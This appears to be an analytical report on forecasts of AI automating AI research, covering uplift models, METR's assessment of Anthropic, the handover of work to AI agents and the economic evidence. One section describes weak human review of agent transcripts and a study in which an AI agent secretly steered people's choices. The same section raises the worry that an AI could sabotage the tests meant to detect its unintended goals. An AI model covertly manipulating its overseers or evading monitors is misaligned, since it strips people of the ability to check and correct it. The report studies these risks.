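Here U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at which AC arrives, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1 in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are U = 2, A = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take just over 21 months from August 2026, so AC arrives in May 2028.

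Along the way, uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June 2027, 9 in November 2027 and 17 in April 2028. Most of the visible change would come in the last year, so AI would be able to replace engineers less than a year and a half after they were working only three times as fast.

The next table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the level required, if uplift is 2 in August 2026.

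| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | AC at uplift 10 | AC at uplift 20 | AC at uplift 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 8 months | September 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 12 months | October 2029 | November 2030 | July 2031 |

The doubling time matters most. Lengthening it from 3.5 months to 12 delays AC by three years if AC requires an uplift of 20. Raising the required uplift from 10 to 32 adds less than two doublings, which is nine months at Kokotajlo's rate.

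The starting point affects the predicted date more than the requirement does because people disagree about it so much. Kokotajlo considered estimates of today's uplift from 1.04, which he treats as close to a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the other two numbers unchanged, AC would arrive in spring 2030 at an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 at an uplift of 4.

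The five-month doubling time is based on little evidence. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so uplift minus 1 doubled roughly every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to five months because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

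The requirement of 20 is another judgment. The full model gives 32, which the authors think is a little too high. The full model also lets growth speed up as AC gets closer, which is one reason Kokotajlo's overall median is six months earlier than May 2028.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found the AI Futures Model too complicated and too dependent on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters instead of 33. He made it deliberately cautious. AI never automates quite all of AI research, and whatever it can't do limits the speed of everything else:

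uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

In this formula, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed of the work. An uplift of 20 requires 95% automation, and an uplift of 100 requires 99%. The last few percent matter so much because going from 95% to 99% multiplies the speed by five, the same factor as going from 0% to 80%.

Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Under his formula for uplift, this means that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, as the three-parameter model assumes. At his starting growth rates, uplift minus 1 would double every five to 14 months, depending on how much automation rises as AI becomes more capable. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of that range, though Kwa's figures cover all AI research, not only coding.

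Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most of his simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher than today's. The results depend mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how readily capability turns into automation. The date moves past 2036 only if both are unfavorable. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

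That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and took his parameter ranges from other forecasters' models and from asking around, so his agreement with them is partly built in. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. He does show that early dates don't depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model, since his model has no separate research taste and no time horizons that grow faster than exponentially.

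### Criticisms and corrections

Faster-than-exponential growth has caused the most argument. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter can move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

This kind of curve can produce an early date almost regardless of the other inputs. Suppose AI's time horizon is 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about 21 months and more than a century of work in 31. It becomes infinite after 40 months, so it passes any required length within that period. With a steady doubling time of four months, the horizon takes 28 months to reach a work-year and more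 than four and a half years to reach a century of work.

The group's earlier model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario, relied heavily on such a curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) criticized the curve and much else, and argued that most of the objections still applied after Lifland updated the model that June. The group defended the idea that growth might speed up but accepted some of the other points. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the bugs and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one of the model's median dates from August 2027 to November 2029.

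A correction of more than two years is large for a forecast that was only about two years ahead. The group still thinks the model was worth publishing, because "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a fair reply to people who would rather not use models at all, and publishing the model did let outsiders find the errors. But it doesn't establish how much to trust the dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later, partly because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

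Relying mainly on uplift makes the disputed curve less important but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the model, the S-shaped curve for coding automation levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so that AI eventually does every coding task. The authors consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because it would leave some tasks to people forever. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The choice affects the date because uplift rises very steeply when few tasks are left for people.

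The August update also fixed a mistake that would have made the model's dates too early. The old version assumed that people alone were producing today's progress, then added AI's help when projecting that progress forward. It therefore counted some of AI's help twice.

The model still has no separate account of training data and assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks that modeling data properly would probably make the dates somewhat later. Halstead suggests that uplift might grow more slowly if AI gets better at coding but stays unreliable in its judgment or poorly aligned with what its users want. Automation itself would then require progress on safety. Halstead also expects more investment in computing power than the model's inputs, last updated in December 2025, allow for, which would make the dates earlier.

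Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for AC. He guessed the parameters for each method before calculating the results. But he made all the guesses himself, and all three methods use the same projections of computing power and research progress. Someone who already expects AC around 2028 may unintentionally choose numbers that lead there. The authors acknowledge that this could have happened, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. Agreement between forecasters who had never seen each other's work would be much stronger evidence.

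Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test models like these as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with what happens. The three-parameter model predicts that uplift will reach 5 by June 2027 if it was 2 in August 2026 and Kokotajlo's doubling time is right. But current estimates of uplift range from 1.04 to 4, so AI companies will have to measure it much better before anyone can tell whether it has reached 5.

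## Evidence from inside AI companies on AI speeding up AI research

If AI has started to speed up AI research, forecasts that extend past trends will give dates that are too late. A milestone that looks four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 is two years away if the pace has since doubled, and closer still if it keeps rising. Forecasters who include this speedup in mathematical models have to estimate how much AI helps researchers today, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of it.

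### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents.

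METR concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader or vaguer ones.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

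Much of the speed-up is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. The newer models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. Forecasts that use only public models may therefore miss an acceleration for months.

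#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the estimate is right, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

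Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration that seemed to coincide with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

People still lead the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions in his statement, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will play a larger part soon.

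METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

#### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

METR acknowledges that a large acceleration would have been surprising beforehand. Improvements get harder to find, so inputs other than computing power would have to grow enormously to double the pace. Most of the METR staff on the project now think such an acceleration has probably happened, but they still disagree.

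METR lists several reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to a normal rate. Finally, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

It could also have underestimated the speed-up. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The pace could rise again if AI takes over more research tasks.

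#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% estimate and the finding about bottlenecks. Outsiders also can't reproduce the AECI result, because they have no access to the unreleased models. The assessment covers only Anthropic, as The Indian Express notes, so it doesn't show whether other companies have sped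 up as much.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to combine it.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to go public when the assessment came out. A finding of rapid progress might please investors but alarm regulators, so it's hard to tell which result the company would have preferred.

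### Trials and surveys of AI's help

METR's own earlier research had a very different result. In the first half of 2025, it ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. That is an uplift of about 0.84.

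The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%.

A small follow-up test suggests that developers may have spent some of the time finding and fixing problems that automated tests missed. METR gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

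The 19% slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. The gap between the developers' believed and actual speed is more relevant today, since most newer estimates of uplift depend on people's judgments of their own speed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up software developers, but METR could no longer run a clean randomized trial. METR researcher Thomas Kwa explains that developers had come to prefer working with AI too strongly for such a trial, and he treats this as evidence that the uplift from AI is now substantial (Kwa, 2026). Developers still willing to give up AI for half of their tasks probably gain less from it than average, so a trial with those volunteers would underestimate its value.

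METR has since turned to surveys, and in the one it published in May 2026, it asked about speed and value separately. Speed uplift compares how long tasks take with and without AI. Value uplift compares how useful the results are to the person, their team or their managers. Speed uplift can exceed value uplift when AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate display of her results 20 times faster than she could by hand, but if she would never have built it otherwise, her research has hardly benefited.

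Anthropic's staff report the largest gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company's. METR had also faulted an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

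Some informed outsiders estimate much smaller gains. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the multiplier was about 1.55 times for research labor as a whole and 1.75 times for engineering. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that reasonably well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail seemed to give estimates closer to 1.5 times than to 4.

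### From faster coding to faster progress

Self-reported uplift, measured uplift and the pace of progress are different quantities. Self-reported uplift is how much faster people believe AI makes them. Measured uplift comes from comparing work done with and without AI. The pace of progress is how quickly a company's models improve, which also depends on computing power, the parts of research where AI helps less, and how hard the next improvement is to find. Researchers could therefore be right that they write code many times faster with AI, even if the models improve only somewhat faster.

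#### The bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five days, so the researcher's output only doubles.

The general formula is:

increase in output = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes it. As g grows without limit, the increase in output approaches 1 / (1 − β). Kwa's timelines model has the same form.

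| Speed-up in coding | Output if coding took 50% of the time | Output if coding took 80% | Output if coding took 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | 1.90 times |
| 5 times | 1.67 times | 2.78 times | 4.17 times |
| 12 times | 1.85 times | 3.75 times | 7.74 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 5 times | 20 times |

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now 12 times faster, infinitely fast coding would speed up their work overall by only another 8%. To go faster than that, the company has to speed up the rest of the work.

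#### What would loosen the limit

AI can also help with the non-coding half of the work. If it made that half 1.3 times faster, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 2 times to 2.6 times. The limit would disappear if AI could also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

The calculation is based on every project needing coding and thinking in fixed proportions, but researchers can also change how they work. Someone who can produce code with almost no effort can try five ideas instead of spending a week working out which one is best.

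Kwa finds some evidence that this is happening. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of their time and they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could have used at most twice as much code. So either they have found ways to substitute code for other work, or much of the new code isn't worth much.

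To estimate their overall output, Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics that lets more of one input partly make up for a lack of another:

U = M^β

U is the researcher's uplift, M is the increase in code, and β is again coding's share of the time. With eight times as much code and a β of one half, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa varied how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, and uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a plausible range.

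The uplift estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same functions, real output has grown 4.4-fold, and uplift is close to 2. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

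Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may be writing more code partly because it has become more fun.

#### Computing power for experiments

Even a researcher with an uplift of 2.5 doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times faster, because experiments need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested this rough rule, which Kwa quotes:

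speed of research = (speed of labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

An uplift of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times faster with the same computing power. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research has also guessed, more cautiously, that even a fourfold increase in the speed of labor would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster.

Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research effort by about 1.6 annually, whether or not AI helps. Computing power therefore limits research less than it would if the supply were fixed. But this growth was already part of the old trend, so it doesn't explain why progress has accelerated.

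The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate researchers' uplift from METR's assessment. METR's doubling and 80% share imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times faster, which would correspond to an uplift between 2.5 and 3. That is close to Kwa's estimate, although he used different data from several months earlier. An uplift of 12 would make progress almost four times faster, which is outside the range METR considers plausible. The calculation ignores the help that AI already gave before October 2025, and the exponents are guesses, so the match with Kwa's estimate may be partly luck.

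| Estimate | Quantity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Measured speed on assigned tasks | 0.84 |
| The same developers' belief afterwards | Self-reported speed | 1.25 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Estimated speed of Anthropic's research labor | 1.55 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Estimated researcher output, from coding agents alone | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Self-reported productivity | About 12 |
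| METR's assessment, October 2026 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 2 |

The AI Futures Project's simple model takes the uplift of software engineers as an input, which none of these estimates measures directly. Given Kwa's figure, the project's assumed uplift of 2 for August 2026 seems reasonable, and perhaps a little low, since engineers spend more of their time on code than researchers do.

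### Handing the work over to AI

As AI does more of the work, the remaining human steps account for more of the delay, which gives companies a strong reason to take people out of the process. Anthropic has reported that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, those sessions would finish in about a fifth of the time.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses what companies have published to examine how far they have handed AI research over to AI. It looks separately at who does the research, who reviews it and who makes the decisions. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

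AI now does most of the hands-on research and engineering work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

Anthropic also grades its research and engineering by how much of each task AI handles. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least does large chunks under close human direction. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work that AI leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August. AI does not yet work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measures, which fits METR's finding.

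Benjamin Todd extrapolates this trend in a post that Zvi quotes. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a little more cautious. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

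These forecasts could easily be too early. The tasks that AI leads today are probably the easiest to hand over, and the remaining ones may take much longer. A company can also run many agents that achieve very little, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that measures such as the share of code written by AI or the number of agent workdays have an uncertain connection to research progress.

#### Reviews and decisions

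Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million transcripts of AI agents' work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those.

A low rate of human review may be safe if the monitors flag the cases that matter. Outside researchers have tested some of the monitors by planting bad behavior in agents' transcripts, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who read the flagged cases. Pistillo and colleagues propose one modeled on US airport security, which projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them.

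Human reviewers are also slow compared with AI agents. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Companies have handed decisions over to AI less than any other part of research. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

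One worry is that a company could hand its research to an AI with goals its developers didn't intend. The AI could then pass those goals on to its successors or sabotage the tests meant to detect them. This could start even at today's pace of research, if AI does enough of the work and people check little enough of it.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and some of them foresaw much of this. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how fast this would happen and what would follow.

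Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on AI that improves itself. The sample therefore favors people who already took the idea seriously, and the 80% figure may not hold across the field.

The researchers also discussed whether companies would release a model that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

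The most common argument for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Many also mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips serving customers can't be used for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected a release mostly said that AI companies need revenue and have to show investors that it is growing.

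METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports the first group's view, since the company's strongest evidence of acceleration came from models it had not yet released. The participants were split over whether governments should set "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, but almost all favored requiring companies to be more open.

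## Economic evidence and the case for a longer wait

AI may have doubled the pace of progress at one company that builds it, but so far it has had very little effect on the American economy as a whole. People who expect a long wait find this unsurprising, because earlier technologies often took decades to change how most people work. Some of their arguments are about what AI can do, and others are only about how quickly people will use it.

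### What the data show so far

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so those 18% employed 32% of workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates how much work AI does. The economists calculate from data on Claude use that AI affects tasks that make up 14% of American work, and they assume people use AI one time in ten when they do those tasks. On that assumption, AI did or helped with about 1.4% of the country's work in mid-2026.

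A simple approximation from the same paper gives the effect on productivity:

productivity gain ≈ s × m × d × a

The total gain is s × m × d × a, where s is labor's share of national income (0.6), m is the share of work that AI affects (0.14), d is how often people use AI for that work (0.10), and a is the gain each time they do. If a is 0.35, which means AI makes the work about 30% cheaper, the total gain is about 0.3%. Total factor productivity, the economy's output for a given amount of labor and capital, normally grows by about 1% a year, so an extra 0.3% spread over two years is hard to detect.

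AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than that. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading developer's revenue growth at five- to sevenfold a year, and Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that AI companies have grown faster than personal computer companies did at the same stage. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts American economic output at more than $30 trillion a year. A company whose revenue rose from $10 billion to $60 billion would have grown sixfold while adding less than 0.2% to that total, even if every dollar counted towards GDP. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than what they gain from using it.

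Spending on data centers can also make it harder to judge AI's economic effect from GDP growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that five large technology companies spent $448 billion on capital investments in 2025. Construction on that scale can raise GDP growth while it lasts, even if the finished data centers make nobody more productive.

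The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues review several studies, including one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it had little connection to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Other researchers have found that the overall mix of occupations is stable and that wages in exposed industries haven't fallen. In late November 2026, Thompson still treated large job losses as an open question in *The five most important debates in AI right now*.

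Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's small economic effects so far are consistent with either a modest eventual impact or the very start of a drastic change. Their scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so we can't tell from today's statistics which is right.

### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI will affect society through the same slow process as electricity and the internet. They count those as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

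AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk Narayanan gave in July, is the latest full defense of the case for a longer wait. He describes four stages by which AI changes the economy. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole industries reorganize around them. The first three stages have gone quickly in software, where models improved, companies built coding agents, and programmers moved from casual experiments to more careful methods. But Narayanan argues that the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software.

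Narayanan's main evidence is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they realized they could deliver electricity wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years, because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labor laws. He expects the idea of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers to fail in the same way.

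The comparison has limits because factory owners had to rebuild their factories, while most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. But new software doesn't make it quicker to retrain staff or rewrite professional rules, the steps Narayanan thinks take longest.

He also makes a large exception to his framework for anything that breaks the historical pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August 2026 essay on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic fits with that because people still lead the research there, but it also suggests that AI has already considerably sped it up.

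#### How long the gap might last

Scott Alexander bases his estimate of the diffusion gap between AI capability and use on the history of the personal computer. After computers became invaluable for most jobs, it took about 20 years before most workers used them. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves that figure and gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years. He gives a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three.

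He gives some chance to a delay of more than ten years, almost all of it because of regulation. Yet he thinks regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. Many office jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere. Liability could be harder to overcome, because a hospital that can be sued for an AI's mistakes may keep paying someone to check its work, however rare those mistakes are.

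Alexander's median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs is 2034. Adding ten years puts the date when AI does half of them in the mid-2040s. This figure is rough because medians don't add exactly.

### Work that AI can't do yet

Other obstacles concern AI's abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that anyone who thinks a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". He thinks current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. That matters in jobs like accounting, which depend on knowledge built up over years. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030, so he must think AI companies will solve this problem soon.

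AI may take longer to outperform people at physical work. Korinek and colleagues classify 62% of American workers as cognitive workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other 38% include builders, cooks, drivers and cleaners. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that even after someone develops robots that can do these jobs, companies will need years to build enough factories to make them. Past predictions about robots also give some reason for caution. A Persuasion (2026) interview with Narayanan mentions a 2017 prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers in Silicon Valley within 18 months.

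Ege Erdil is one of the best-known forecasters who expect a longer wait. He helped run Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his reasons include AI's slow progress in acting independently, using common sense and handling physical tasks. He appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as picking up a sock, but do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. Not all skeptics accept this argument, and Narayanan has called the paradox "neither true nor useful".

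*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, and reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

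One of the leading advocates of a longer wait expects it to last about 14 years. His date is slightly earlier than 2042, the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though what he means by full automation may not be exactly the same as HLMI. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a realistic plan whichever of them is right.

#### Tasks that stay human

A few tasks that only people can do could hold back the whole economy, much as the steps AI can't do hold back research. When AI makes some work cheap, people spend more of their money on work that is still expensive.

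Suppose AI did all cognitive work for free, but the other 38% of work still needed people. If we ignore capital and use Korinek and colleagues' assumption about how easily tasks can replace each other, output could rise at most about sevenfold (1/0.376²), even after everyone moved into the remaining jobs. That would change the economy enormously, but AI would still not count as HLMI.

#### Capability or only use

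| Obstacle | Delays what AI can do? | Delays its use? | Milestones it could push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganizing firms and retraining staff | No | Yes | None directly |
| Regulation of particular jobs, and liability | No | Yes | None directly |
| Knowledge that workers gain on the job | Yes | Yes | All the broad ones |
| Physical work | Yes | Yes | HLMI and full automation of labor |
| Shortages of chips and electricity | Yes, by slowing AI research | Yes | Potentially all |
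| Customers who prefer people | No | Yes | None |

Narayanan's central argument is about reorganizing firms and industries, so it could be entirely right even if none of the milestones is directly delayed. Slow adoption by customers could still delay them indirectly, because AI companies would earn less and might have less to spend on computing power.

### What forecasters expect if AI progresses quickly

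Karger and colleagues separated opinions about AI's abilities from opinions about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy overall, and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
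- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

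The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth, which averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

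The economists expected labor productivity around 2030 to grow by 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate one and 3.2% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs.

These are surprisingly small effects for machines that surpass people at most tasks for the same price. The economists most often explained them by slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

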